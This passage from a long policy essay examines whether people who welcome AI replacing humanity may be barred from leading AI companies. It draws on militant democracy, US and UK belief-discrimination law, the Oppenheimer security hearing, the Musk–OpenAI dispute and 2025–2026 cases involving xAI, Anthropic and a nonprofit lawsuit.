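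Anna's essays are a harder case. If she writes that the interests of AIs outweigh those of people, she places all citizens below beings who aren't citizens, whereas a neo-Nazi places some citizens below others. Her insistence on consent is the best evidence that she still treats people as equals whose agreement counts. Even so, a board could refuse to let her direct AI because citizens would like someone in charge who wants them to live, which is a reason that people of any philosophy could accept.

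Pennanen collects several objections to Quong's kind of prevention. Michele Bocchiola thinks it may often be impossible to establish whether a threat is real. Martha Nussbaum warns that a government that denigrates people's doctrines suggests that the people themselves are worth less. Cass Sunstein found that people who discuss a subject only with those who agree with them tend to become more extreme. Successionists already meet by invitation and speak anonymously, so excluding them from public debate could leave them talking only to one another.

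Karl Loewenstein, a legal scholar who had left Nazi Germany for the United States, had watched fascists use free speech and elections to destroy both. In 1937 he coined the term "militant democracy" for a democracy that defends itself before its enemies take power. According to The Loop's *Democratising militant democracy?*, his proposed measures included restrictions on rights and bans on parties, and he never gave them a systematic moral justification. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, presented Finland, which faced radicals on both left and right, as an example of what such measures could achieve. Croce (2024), in *Democracy constrained or militant*, argues that his approach can itself damage democracy.

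Like Loewenstein's fascists, Ben would leave nobody a second chance to stop him if he succeeded. But he doesn't need votes, so banning his party would achieve nothing, and a militant democracy would have to control access to frontier systems instead. Loewenstein's reasoning would apply to Anna only if she settled for a majority vote. A referendum vote of 60 per cent to 40 to end the human race would be as final as a vote to abolish elections, and militant democrats would want to bar any majority from deciding the question.

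Karl Popper's paradox of tolerance is that a society that tolerates everyone, including people determined to end tolerance, may lose it altogether. But in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he wrote that suppressing intolerant philosophies would be most unwise as long as rational argument and public opinion could keep them in check. He claimed a right to suppress them, by force if necessary, only if their followers refused to argue and answered with fists or pistols. Fücks, in *No Freedom for the Enemies of Freedom?*, mistakenly writes that Popper demanded zero tolerance for the intolerant and that this gave rise to the idea of militant democracy, which Loewenstein had set out in articles published eight years before Popper's book.

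Popper would therefore argue with Anna. Ben is a harder case for him, because Ben might debate courteously and then release the model anyway. Popper was thinking of movements that could be recognized by their contempt for argument, but someone who could replace humanity by releasing a model need not show that contempt.

### Religious tests and *Robel*

Article VI of the US Constitution says that "no religious Test shall ever be required" for any federal office or public trust. The same sentence requires officials to swear or affirm that they will support the Constitution, which is a promise about conduct rather than a statement of faith. States can't impose religious tests either. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled under the First Amendment that Maryland couldn't refuse to make a man a notary because he wouldn't declare a belief in God.

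Most successionists don't describe their view as a religion, so Article VI might not protect them. The First Amendment's protection of speech and association is broader, but it leaves presidents some freedom in choosing advisers. Since 1980 the Supreme Court has allowed officials to consider party loyalty where it is an appropriate requirement for doing a job effectively. By similar reasoning, a president could probably require the White House's senior AI adviser to want humans to survive, but could not require this of White House electricians.

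The closest precedent on dangerous work is *United States v. Robel* (1967). Eugene Robel was a machinist at a Seattle shipyard and a member of the Communist Party. The law that Truman had tried to block with his veto made it a crime for members of certain Communist organisations to work in any "defense facility", and in August 1962 the Secretary of Defense designated the shipyard as one. Robel stayed in his job, and prosecutors charged him in 1963. He went straight back to work after his arrest. He faced up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine, although he had apparently worked there for more than ten years without incident and without hiding his membership.

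The trial judge dismissed the charge by interpreting the law to cover only active members who intended to further the party's unlawful aims. The Supreme Court thought this rewrote the law, and instead struck down the ban by six votes to two. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that the ban established "guilt by association alone". It covered passive members, members who didn't know of the party's unlawful aims or disagreed with them, and people in jobs where they could do no harm. Warren left Congress free to write a narrower law barring people from sensitive positions they would use to disrupt defence production.

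Two other opinions show how close the question was. Justice William Brennan agreed that Robel should win, but thought some facilities might be so essential that Congress could exclude every party member from them. He objected mainly that the law gave the Secretary of Defense no meaningful standard for choosing facilities and gave workers no way to challenge the choice. Justice Byron White dissented, arguing that many members undoubtedly were a threat and that it was "exceedingly difficult" to identify them before they acted. He thought Congress could take precautions, especially since the law affected only about 1 per cent of the country's industrial establishments.

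Supporters of a belief test for AI would need White's argument, but it is weaker when applied to successionists than it was for Communists. The government had spent years establishing, before a special board and then in the courts, that the Communist Party was under foreign control and disciplined its members. Successionists have no party, membership list or chain of command. But a court might accept more precaution for someone who directs a frontier AI company, and might endanger everyone, than for a machinist who could damage a ship.

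If Congress barred everyone who accepts human replacement from working at AI companies, the ban would probably fail for the same reasons as the one in *Robel*. It would cover Anna as well as Ben, and the cooks as well as the chief executive. Congress would have a better chance with a law that removed people from sensitive posts on evidence that they meant to release a dangerous system without authority. That law would regulate plans to act, which is close to regulating conduct.

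### What employers, investors and voters may do

The First Amendment restrains governments, not private companies. In most American states, a company can dismiss people for their opinions unless a contract prevents it, but federal law forbids dismissing them for their religion.

California, where several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters, is stricter. Its Labor Code forbids employers from controlling employees' political activities or threatening to dismiss them to make them follow or abandon a political course. In 1979 the state's Supreme Court held that political activity includes campaigning for a cause, such as gay rights, as well as for a party. An engineer dismissed for campaigning outside work for AIs to have legal rights, or for a ban on superintelligence, would therefore have a strong claim. It is less clear that the code protects someone who only tells colleagues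 over lunch that human extinction would be fine.

British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects beliefs more directly. The leading case began when Tim Nicholson, head of sustainability at the property company Grainger, lost his job in July 2008. Grainger called it redundancy, but he claimed the company had discriminated against him for his beliefs about climate change. In November 2009, the Employment Appeal Tribunal ruled that a belief in climate change could count as a "philosophical belief" under the anti-discrimination rules of the time (UK Human Rights Blog, *The Grainger case*, 2010). The Equality Act 2010 now provides the same protection. The judge, Michael Burton, set five criteria for such beliefs, which Anna and Ben would probably meet as follows.

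| The belief must | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| be genuinely held | Yes | Yes |
| be a belief, not just an opinion based on the information now available | Probably | Probably |
| concern a weighty and substantial aspect of human life and behaviour | Yes | Yes |
| be cogent, serious, cohesive and important | Probably | Probably |
| be worthy of respect in a democratic society, compatible with human dignity and not in conflict with others' fundamental rights | Probably | No |

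Some parts of the successionist case fit the second criterion better than others. Sutton's forecast that the most intelligent beings will gain power looks like an opinion based on present evidence, which better evidence could change. His claim that people should welcome succession is closer to a belief. According to Thompsons' *Grainger plc and ors v Nicholson*, the first tribunal declined to judge whether Nicholson's views were valid, but was impressed that he lived by them. Daniel Faggella, who organises events to promote worthy successors, could also say that he acts on his views, unlike a provocateur who posts about extinction to gain followers.

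Sincerity alone isn't enough for a belief to qualify. Crilly describes Mark Harron, who worked for Dorset Police and believed that public service wasted money improperly. At a preliminary hearing, a tribunal accepted that his belief was sincere but found that it did not meet the criteria. Successionism is more likely to qualify as weighty and serious, because it is about the fate of the species and has an academic literature.

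An employer's best argument against Anna would be that wanting humanity to end is incompatible with human dignity. But in 2021 the Appeal Tribunal held that only views comparable to Nazism or totalitarianism should be excluded on this ground. Anna's belief would probably not be excluded, because she would take nothing from anyone without their agreement. Ben's readiness to override everyone would count heavily against him. No tribunal seems to have ruled on successionism. Even if Anna's belief qualified for protection, a company could discipline her for breaking safety rules. It could also try to show that wanting humans to survive was a genuine requirement for a particular job. This would be much easier to show for a job like deciding when to release models than for payroll work.

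Investors have more freedom than employers. They can refuse to fund a founder for almost any reason, or make funding conditional on a charter that commits the company to human survival. Voters can reject a candidate because of the candidate's faith or philosophy, since Article VI limits only the government.

In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that government officials may not coerce private parties into punishing speech on the government's behalf. The Constitution would not apply if a company decided on its own not to promote successionists, but it might if the company did so because an official had threatened its contracts.

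### The case against Oppenheimer

Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear weapons. In October 1949, soon after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the committee recommended against a crash programme to build the far more powerful hydrogen bomb. Its reasons were technical, strategic, political and moral. President Truman decided in January 1950 to go ahead anyway.

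Oppenheimer also had a left-wing past. His brother, his wife and a former fiancée had all been Communists, and he had given money through the party until 1942. In late 1942 or early 1943 a friend, Haakon Chevalier, told him of a way to pass technical information to the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer refused but waited months to report the approach. He then told security officers an invented story to protect Chevalier.

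The government had known most of this for years. An online history, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, describes what changed in 1953. Lewis Strauss, whom Oppenheimer had humiliated at a congressional hearing in 1949, became chairman of the Commission and told President Eisenhower that he couldn't do the job if Oppenheimer had any connection with it. In November William Borden, a former congressional aide, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was "more probably than not" a Soviet agent. A security official at the Commission called the allegations a rehash of old material, but the White House feared that Senator Joseph McCarthy would exploit them. Eisenhower ordered a "blank wall" between Oppenheimer and the country's secrets. Strauss then offered to let Oppenheimer resign, but he refused.

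The formal charges against Oppenheimer arrived on 23 December 1953 in a letter, *K. D. Nichols, General Manager, AEC, to J. R. Oppenheimer* (Nichols, 1953). Most concerned Communist associations before and during the war, including a newspaper subscription and the politics of his wife's earlier husband. The letter also covered the Chevalier affair. Finally, Nichols accused Oppenheimer of opposing the hydrogen bomb on moral and other grounds, continuing to oppose it after it became national policy, and persuading other scientists not to work on it. Only some of these charges concerned his actions rather than his opinions.

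Strauss chose the three-member board, which heard forty witnesses in secret from 12 April to 6 May 1954. The FBI illegally tapped the telephones of Oppenheimer and his lawyers, and passed reports of their conversations to Strauss and to the lawyer presenting the Commission's case. That lawyer received a security clearance in eight days, but Oppenheimer's lawyers did not get theirs in time, so they could not read secret documents that the other side used against him.

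### How the board and the Commission weighed his opinions

The board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance, although all three members thought he was loyal. It found that he was unusually good at keeping secrets and had not openly opposed the hydrogen bomb after Truman's decision. But it found that the project would have moved faster if he had "enthusiastically supported" it. According to Time's *THE ATOM*, the majority called his conduct in the programme "sufficiently disturbing" to raise doubts about employing him again. They also cited his disregard for security rules, his susceptibility to influence and a lack of candour. The dissenter, Ward Evans, wrote that Oppenheimer had not hindered the hydrogen bomb.

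Oppenheimer's lawyer, Lloyd Garrison, asked how scientists could risk advising the government if a later board might weigh their enthusiasm for an official programme. The council of the American Physical Society made a similar protest in a statement published by AIP. The council declined to judge whether Oppenheimer met the requirements for clearance and objected only to the board's use of the advice he had given.

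On 29 June the Commission voted four to one against Oppenheimer. In its majority opinion, the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) said that he had been entitled to his view on the hydrogen bomb, and that neither the Commission nor the board had attached importance to that view. This is hard to reconcile with what the board wrote. The Commission based its decision on "fundamental defects" in his character and on his associations. It gave six examples of false or contradictory statements, starting with the story about Chevalier, which Oppenheimer now admitted was a "tissue of lies". It also noted that he had met Chevalier in Paris as recently as December 1953.

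Thomas Murray voted with the majority for his own reasons. Murray (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, thought it dangerous to condemn a man for errors of judgement, yet was the only commissioner to find Oppenheimer disloyal. Henry Smyth, the only physicist on the Commission, dissented. Smyth (1954), in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, held that the only question was whether Oppenheimer might reveal secrets, and saw no sign after 11 years of surveillance that he ever had. Smyth called the lie about Chevalier inexcusable, but thought the rest of the evidence weak and doubted that Oppenheimer would make the same mistake again.

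The Commission could have ended the government's use of Oppenheimer's advice without deciding whether he was a security risk. His contract as a consultant was due to expire on 30 June, the day after the decision, and one commissioner's statement discussed letting it lapse.

On 16 December 2022 the energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm, vacated the Atomic Energy Commission's 1954 decision against Oppenheimer. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says the Commission used a flawed process that broke its own regulations. Her order did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had a security clearance. He had died in 1967, so the order restored only his reputation.

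### Judging scientists by their opinions

Almost everyone who judged Oppenheimer, including the board's majority in its report, agreed that nobody should lose a post for an opinion. But his opinions still came into the case, first as a lack of enthusiasm and then, arguably, as the reason his enemies went looking for lies he had told 11 years earlier. A rule against testing beliefs therefore gives little protection if the people applying it can choose whose old misconduct to investigate. An AI company could treat an unpopular researcher the same way, by searching years of messages for a breach it would overlook in anyone else.

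The case also weakens the claim that conduct rules and belief tests are easy to tell apart. Oppenheimer had lied to security officers about an approach on behalf of a foreign power. Under a strict conduct rule, applied fairly, he might have lost his clearance in 1943, when the government needed him most. In 1949, Oppenheimer himself defended judging people by their conduct in a letter to a newspaper that had reported his testimony about the physicist Bernard Peters's Communist past. Smyth thought the letter expressed Oppenheimer's belief that a scientist should not lose a teaching job over political views. Oppenheimer explained the letter by saying that the people around him overwhelmingly thought such a man should keep his post unless his past was criminal or his views had "led him to wicked actions".

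But Oppenheimer's views were unlike a successionist's. The opinion held against him was that his country should hesitate before building a weapon that could kill millions of people. The nearest equivalent today is a researcher who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous to build, and a government in a hurry to build it would be more likely to test for that view than for successionism. Anyone designing a belief test to protect humanity should expect that someone may later use it against the people most worried about humanity.

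Oppenheimer was also an adviser, whose job was to give opinions. Other people decided whether to build the hydrogen bomb, and they overruled him. A chief executive who accepts human replacement may have nobody above them who can overrule them. Smyth also only had to judge whether Oppenheimer would keep secrets, and he had 11 years of surveillance to go on. No such record exists for the choice a successionist might face, because nobody has yet had to decide whether to release a system that could replace humans.

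## How companies, courts and governments have handled the matter

In 2015 Elon Musk helped to start a competitor to Google because, he says, he thought a man with Larry Page's attitude to human survival should not lead the AI field alone. Page ran Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind the year before, and the special voting shares he and his co-founder held made him almost impossible to dismiss. The US government could end Oppenheimer's influence over nuclear weapons by taking away his clearance, but Musk had no similar power over Page.

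### Larry Page and the founding of OpenAI

In April 2026, Musk told the court about Page's "speciesist" remark and said he had then wondered what the opposite of Google would be. His answer was "An open-source nonprofit", according to Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. He added that Page refused to speak to him again after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, a leading AI researcher, to OpenAI.

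The date of the quarrel is uncertain. Roytburg reports that Musk placed the decisive conversation in 2015, but Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk dates it to 2013. If Isaacson is right, Musk waited two years before acting, and Google bought DeepMind in the meantime. In that case, Google's growing lead may have worried him as much as Page's philosophy did.

Emails that came out in the lawsuit point to other motives. Sam Altman wrote to Musk on 25 May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he suggested that five people, including himself, Musk and Bill Gates, should govern the project and decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when this wasn't obvious. Musk replied, "Agree on all". Their early plan gave five people much the same discretion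 that Musk feared Page would have.

Musk's explanations from the time are about concentrated power. In February 2016 he told Greg Brockman, another co-founder, that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In April he wrote that AI's power should be widely distributed and that no one company or person should control it, adding, "That is why we created OpenAI." He didn't mention Page's remark in either email. He may have preferred to keep a private quarrel out of business correspondence, but the omission leaves his testimony, given a decade later in a lawsuit he wanted to win, as the main evidence that Page's belief was decisive.

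OpenAI's founders were also concerned about profit-driven AI development. According to evidence that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes, Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more safely than the profit-driven companies controlled by Page and Sergey Brin at Google and by Mark Zuckerberg at Facebook. Their concern included Facebook even though nobody has suggested that Zuckerberg called anyone a speciesist. Altman gave a further reason in his testimony, which Click2Houston (2026) quotes: the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". That principle would apply equally to Page and Musk, whatever their views on humanity.

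Page's remark may well have strengthened Musk's resolve, but the founders had several reasons for starting OpenAI, and some of them would probably have wanted a rival to Google whatever Page believed.

Starting a rival company is also an odd response to Page's beliefs, since he stayed at the head of Google's parent company until December 2019 and Google kept building AI. To use invented numbers, if Google alone had a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a more careful rival had a 3 per cent chance, the total risk with both at work would be about 8.8 per cent. The rival reduces the danger only if it makes Google more careful or gets far enough ahead to change what Google does, and competition could just as easily make both companies hurry.

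### The fight for control of OpenAI

OpenAI (2024) responded to Musk's lawsuit by publishing selected emails and messages from the founders' 2017 negotiations over a for-profit company. By OpenAI's account, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, "absolute control" and the post of chief executive.

One of the published emails reflects better on Musk than OpenAI's summary of it does. On 13 September 2017 he wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", the part OpenAI highlights, but added that this would "change quickly". He had in mind a board that might grow to sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence.

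Sutskever and Brockman turned Musk down a week later. They wrote that his terms could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had told them he didn't want this, but his negotiating had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. They reminded him that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and said it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to.

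Musk said he founded OpenAI out of loyalty to the human species. His partners didn't accuse him of wanting to harm anyone, but they didn't think his motive was a reason to trust him with sole control. Their objection would apply to any founder, regardless of philosophy.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman tried to find out what Altman believed. They told him that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand his "cost function", an engineer's term for what someone is trying to achieve or avoid. They said his reasons for wanting to be chief executive kept changing, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. They had worked with him for almost two years and had strong reasons to get the answer right. An outside panel trying to learn a stranger's view of human extinction would have much less evidence.

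Musk replied nine minutes later that he had "had enough". He left the following February, after proposing that Tesla, his car company, absorb OpenAI.

Altman told the jury in 2026 that, during the negotiations, the co-founders had also asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died, and Musk had said that perhaps it should pass to his children. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Altman added that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but wouldn't sign a contract to that effect. OpenAI had also written about the children before the trial, but both accounts come from Musk's opponents, and in Altman's version Musk said he hadn't thought about it much. Still, the co-founders had noticed a weakness in choosing leaders by their beliefs. However much Musk cared about humanity, his heirs might not, and nobody could have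 checked the heirs' beliefs in 2017.

A quarrel over who could safely lead AI produced two more companies competing to build it. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 under the control of its nonprofit. Musk did not control that company. In 2023 he founded xAI, which he did control, and SpaceX, his rocket company, later acquired it.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's purpose as a charity. According to Capital Brief, he asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. He based the case on their conduct, saying they had broken promises about what OpenAI was for.

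Elon Musk's lawyers wanted jurors in the OpenAI trial to consider human extinction. His lead lawyer, Steven Molo, told Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, "We all could die because of AI", and cited Stuart Russell as the leading expert. She wouldn't allow it. According to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, she found it ironic that Musk ran a company in the same field despite these risks, and suspected that plenty of people didn't want to "put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands". The A.V. Club's *OpenAI trial judge tells Elon Musk to knock it off* gives slightly different wording and adds that she said the court was "not going to get into that business".

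The judge had a sound legal reason to exclude the question of whether AI might kill everyone, since it had little bearing on whether OpenAI's managers had misused a charity. SecurityWeek reports that she had already warned the lawyers, particularly Musk's, to keep to his claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. If she had allowed the question, OpenAI's lawyers could have spent days on Musk's own record, and the jurors would have had to decide which billionaire would better protect humanity.

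The jurors still heard a good deal about character. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's honesty with testimony from former OpenAI leaders and asked about OpenAI's dealings with companies in which he held a stake. Altman answered that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, said Musk had known early on that OpenAI planned a for-profit arm and had objected only after ChatGPT succeeded. Courthouse News reports that Savitt called this "a tale of two Elons". Both sides argued about candour, money and the wish for control, which a jury can judge from documents and witnesses. Protesters regularly denounced both men outside the courthouse, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

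On 18 May 2026, the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, so the judge had to decide herself, and Michigan Public (2026) reports that she agreed with them at once. Musk had three years to sue, and the jury found that he had known about the behaviour he complained of as early as 2021. Fortune (2026) notes that the jury never ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original structure. Musk said he would appeal.

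The verdict therefore doesn't settle whether Altman should lead OpenAI, and it has no bearing on whether Page was fit to lead Google. It does suggest how a lawsuit might one day remove the head of an AI company. A plaintiff would have to sue in time and show that the leader broke a legal duty, such as a duty to a charity. Accusing the leader of not caring whether humans survive would help only if it explained the breach.

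### Michael Druggan's departure from xAI

Michael Druggan worked at xAI and posted his opinions about AI on X. In 2025 he announced that he no longer worked for the company because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". Hendrycks, who quotes the announcement, calls the opinions accelerationist.

That is an outsider's label, and Hendrycks does not reproduce the posts or give xAI's side. Druggan's announcement alone does not show whether managers dismissed him or he agreed to go. It is also unclear whether they objected to his opinion, his decision to publish it, or his tone.

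xAI may have objected to the opinion itself, which would amount to a belief test, or only to the publicity. If publicity was the problem, a colleague who held the same opinion but never posted about it would have kept his job, and humanity would have been no safer. That explanation fits better with Musk's remarks that July. Presenting a new version of xAI's chatbot Grok, he said he expected AI to be good for humanity but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the possibility that it wouldn't be (Fortune, 2025). Being resigned to a bad outcome is different from welcoming replacement, but a company whose owner says this publicly would find it awkward to police its staff's philosophy very strictly.

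Another former xAI engineer, Devin Kim, says he lost his job for nearly the opposite reason. He is suing the company in California, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He alleges that he repeatedly complained to supervisors that xAI was failing to prioritise safety in developing Grok, and that it fired him in September 2025, before he could give a planned presentation to its leaders. If both men's accounts are accurate, xAI parted in the same year with an employee who had posted accelerationist opinions and one who thought it was neglecting safety. A company that wanted to protect humanity from reckless developers would have had good reason to keep Kim.

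Druggan's case is a poor guide to how a board would treat a chief executive, because Hendrycks identifies him only as an employee, and a company can part with an employee far more easily than with its leader. The case does support the suspicion that staff who accept human replacement have learned to keep quiet, since anyone at xAI who agreed with Druggan could read his announcement.

### Accusations before legislatures

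David Krueger told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that some AI developers want AI to replace humanity. Among the reasons he gives for companies carrying on despite the danger, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, are that they think somebody else will build the technology if they don't and that they want to make "tons of money". Picking up another witness's remark, he says that some people want to usher in a "new species". They see AI replacing humanity as "the natural next step in evolution", which he calls "an incredibly antisocial attitude".

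Krueger's charge is accurate but vague. He says "some people" and points to public comments, and Richard Sutton and Guillaume Verdon have indeed both written in favour of succession or indifference to biology. But he doesn't name anyone, or say how many people he means or whether any of them runs a company. A listener could easily conclude that the heads of the big firms want humans gone, although Krueger himself thinks they are frightened of what they are building.

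Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses from being sued over their evidence, so people can tell legislators things they might not dare to publish. But the people they accuse may not be there to reply. A committee that wanted to act on such a charge would have to call the developers concerned and question them.

Krueger instead wanted governments to restrict the supply of computer chips, because nobody can continue the AI race at its present speed without huge numbers of them and the energy to run them. A limit on chips would apply equally to developers who accept human replacement and those who fear it. In his evidence, he gave the human-replacement view as one reason companies won't stop by themselves. The case for restricting chips doesn't depend on that view, since greed and the fear of being overtaken are enough to keep a race going.

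Some of the best-known exchanges in other legislatures concern the danger of AI rather than developers' motives. In January 2023 Michael Cohen, an Oxford researcher, told the British House of Commons science committee that superhuman AI could kill everyone. At a US Senate hearing that May, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out an old statement by Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Neither Cohen nor Blumenthal was accusing developers of wanting humans to disappear. If a developer says that AI might end humanity, a legislator should ask what safeguards exist. If the developer also says that this would be acceptable, there is the further question of who should apply those safeguards.

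### Anthropic and the US government

On 27 February 2026, President Donald Trump and Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, declared Anthropic a national security threat to the supply chain, a label for suppliers whose products might endanger the government's own systems. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, they barred Anthropic and any business that used its products from government contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the government use its AI for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control.

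This dispute was not about human replacement. Neither side claimed that Anthropic's leaders wanted it, and one of the company's two conditions was that humans keep control of weapons. Dispatches reports that OpenAI quickly agreed to do what Anthropic would not, and that Musk promised "patriotic" support and arranged for the military to use Grok on classified systems.

The government was entitled to buy its military software from a supplier that imposed no restrictions, just as a board may choose a different chief executive. But officials went well beyond that when they threatened every contractor that used Anthropic's products. Anthropic could have lost not only the government as a customer but also much of its business with companies that had no part in the dispute.

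Anthropic sued, arguing among other things that the government was punishing it for speaking out. The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against people for protected speech. A company making this claim must show that its speech was a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government can answer that it would have done the same anyway. On 26 March 2026 Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures, finding that Anthropic was likely to succeed in its claim of retaliation. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered a second case. Both rulings were preliminary and did not settle whether the government had broken the law.

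The episode is still relevant to supporters of belief tests. If a government barred successionists from AI companies, the people it excluded would make the same claim, that it had punished them for an opinion, and judges would look through officials' statements for signs of hostility. The government would have a stronger case if it could point to something the person had done, such as disabling a safety check, than if it had only an essay or a remark at a party.

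The episode also suggests a risk in letting the government run such a test. Hendrycks wants the US government eventually to block utilitarians' influence in AI companies, and he thinks Anthropic has the strongest concentration of them. The same government had already declared Anthropic a security threat because of the company's limits on surveillance and weapons. If officials had had the power to exclude utilitarians, they could have used it in that dispute, and they would have found plenty to cite in the philosophical writings of Anthropic's staff. Companies could expect officials to apply the test most strictly when they refused the government something, even if they had refused in order to keep humans in control.

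### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and Public Citizen itself, a consumer group.

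The plaintiffs rely partly on statements by the companies' leaders. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they cite cyberattacks and other harmful actions by AI systems, and the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology might someday destroy humanity. They argue that no other industry may treat unsafe products as inevitable, "much less ones that could kill us all". Public Citizen's headline puts bioweapons and cyberattacks first. That may be good tactics, since a judge can examine a past cyberattack but can only estimate the chance of extinction.

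The plaintiffs are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (using AI systems to build better ones) and developing AGI or superintelligence. When Bot Mutiny published its report, the day after the filing, no court had ruled on the allegations and no company had filed a response.

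Before a court considers the danger, the groups must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they object to, as private parties suing under this law have had to do since 2004. A risk that everyone shares isn't enough. In 2023 California's Supreme Court made it easier for organisations to show a loss by ruling that staff time and other resources diverted to fighting a practice can count. The groups will presumably have to show a loss of that kind.

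Executives' warnings could be valuable evidence in lawsuits against their companies. Courts normally exclude out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true, but they make an exception for an opponent's own statements. If a chief executive has said that AI could destroy humanity, plaintiffs can use the remark to show that the company knew of the danger. The company can reply that its leader was talking about AI in general, including systems built by careless rivals, and that people who warn about a danger are more likely to guard against it. A warning also can't establish how likely the danger is, because the executive may be wrong.

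In *Musk v. OpenAI*, the judge kept extinction out because it had little to do with a dispute over a charity. In the San Francisco case, the danger of AI is central. Executives' beliefs about the risk should therefore matter to the court, but their feelings about human extinction probably won't. If one defendant's leader dreaded the end of humanity and another's thought it would be fine, but both had known of the same danger and taken the same precautions, the plaintiffs would be entitled to the same order against both companies, or to none. The plaintiffs might use the second leader's opinion to help explain why a company had ignored a warning, but they could win without it.

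The lawsuit could also discourage the people the public most needs to hear from. Plaintiffs can quote a leader who has spoken frankly about extinction, but not one who would accept it and has never said so. Company lawyers may therefore tell executives to stop talking about the subject. They can't silence everyone, because public companies must tell investors about serious risks, and employees can still resign and speak.

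### Motive, dismissal, accusation and evidence

The table sorts the cases by what people did with a developer's belief.

| Use of the belief | Case | Whose belief, and about what | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive for a rival | OpenAI, 2015 | Page, on human survival (by Musk's account) | Musk and others founded a competitor, and Page kept his post |
| Ground for dismissal | xAI, 2025 | Druggan, on "AI philosophy" | He left, by his own account because of his posts |
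| Political charge | Canadian ethics committee | Unnamed people in the industry, on replacement | Krueger argued for limits on chips |
| Political charge | Anthropic, 2026 | The company, on military uses of AI | The government banned its products, and a judge temporarily blocked the ban |
| Legal evidence | San Francisco lawsuit, 2026 | Company leaders, on the danger of AI | No ruling by 13 November |

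Page was the most powerful person whose views on replacement came into any of these cases, and his only known loss was a friendship. Druggan, an employee, seems to be the only person who has lost a job over such opinions. If these beliefs matter because a few people have enormous discretion, the penalty has so far been misdirected.

The amount of proof required also varied a great deal. Musk could act on his own memory of a conversation, and xAI needed only to want an employee gone. Krueger had to satisfy only a committee that was gathering opinions. Judges required more, and the human-replacement view then dropped out of the argument. The court in Oakland ruled on a time limit, the courts in Anthropic's case dealt with retaliation and national security, and the San Francisco plaintiffs are relying on what executives knew about the danger. None of these courts had to decide whether someone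 who accepts the end of humanity may direct AI. Congress, as Swenson notes, has not regulated the technology at all.

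## Rules that bind developers whatever they believe

Legislators could limit what AI developers can do without regulating their opinions. Similarly, a depositor doesn't need to know whether the bank manager wants to abolish money, as long as the manager can't take the deposits.

Three invented people can help test this idea. Nadia runs a frontier company and would prefer AI to replace humanity, but has never broken a safety rule. Omar is a researcher who thinks replacement could be acceptable in theory, and he is the most careful tester on his team. Judith, an executive at a rival company, wants humans to survive, but cuts tests short to release models before competitors do.

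### Making human survival a fixed aim

A company can write human survival into its charter. Anthropic and the for-profit arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Both purposes refer to benefiting humanity.

Under that wording, someone who agreed with Robin Hanson that AIs are "literally our descendants" could argue that a world of AIs and no people would benefit humanity. A stricter charter would specify that living human beings must benefit and require the company to keep the ability to shut down its systems.

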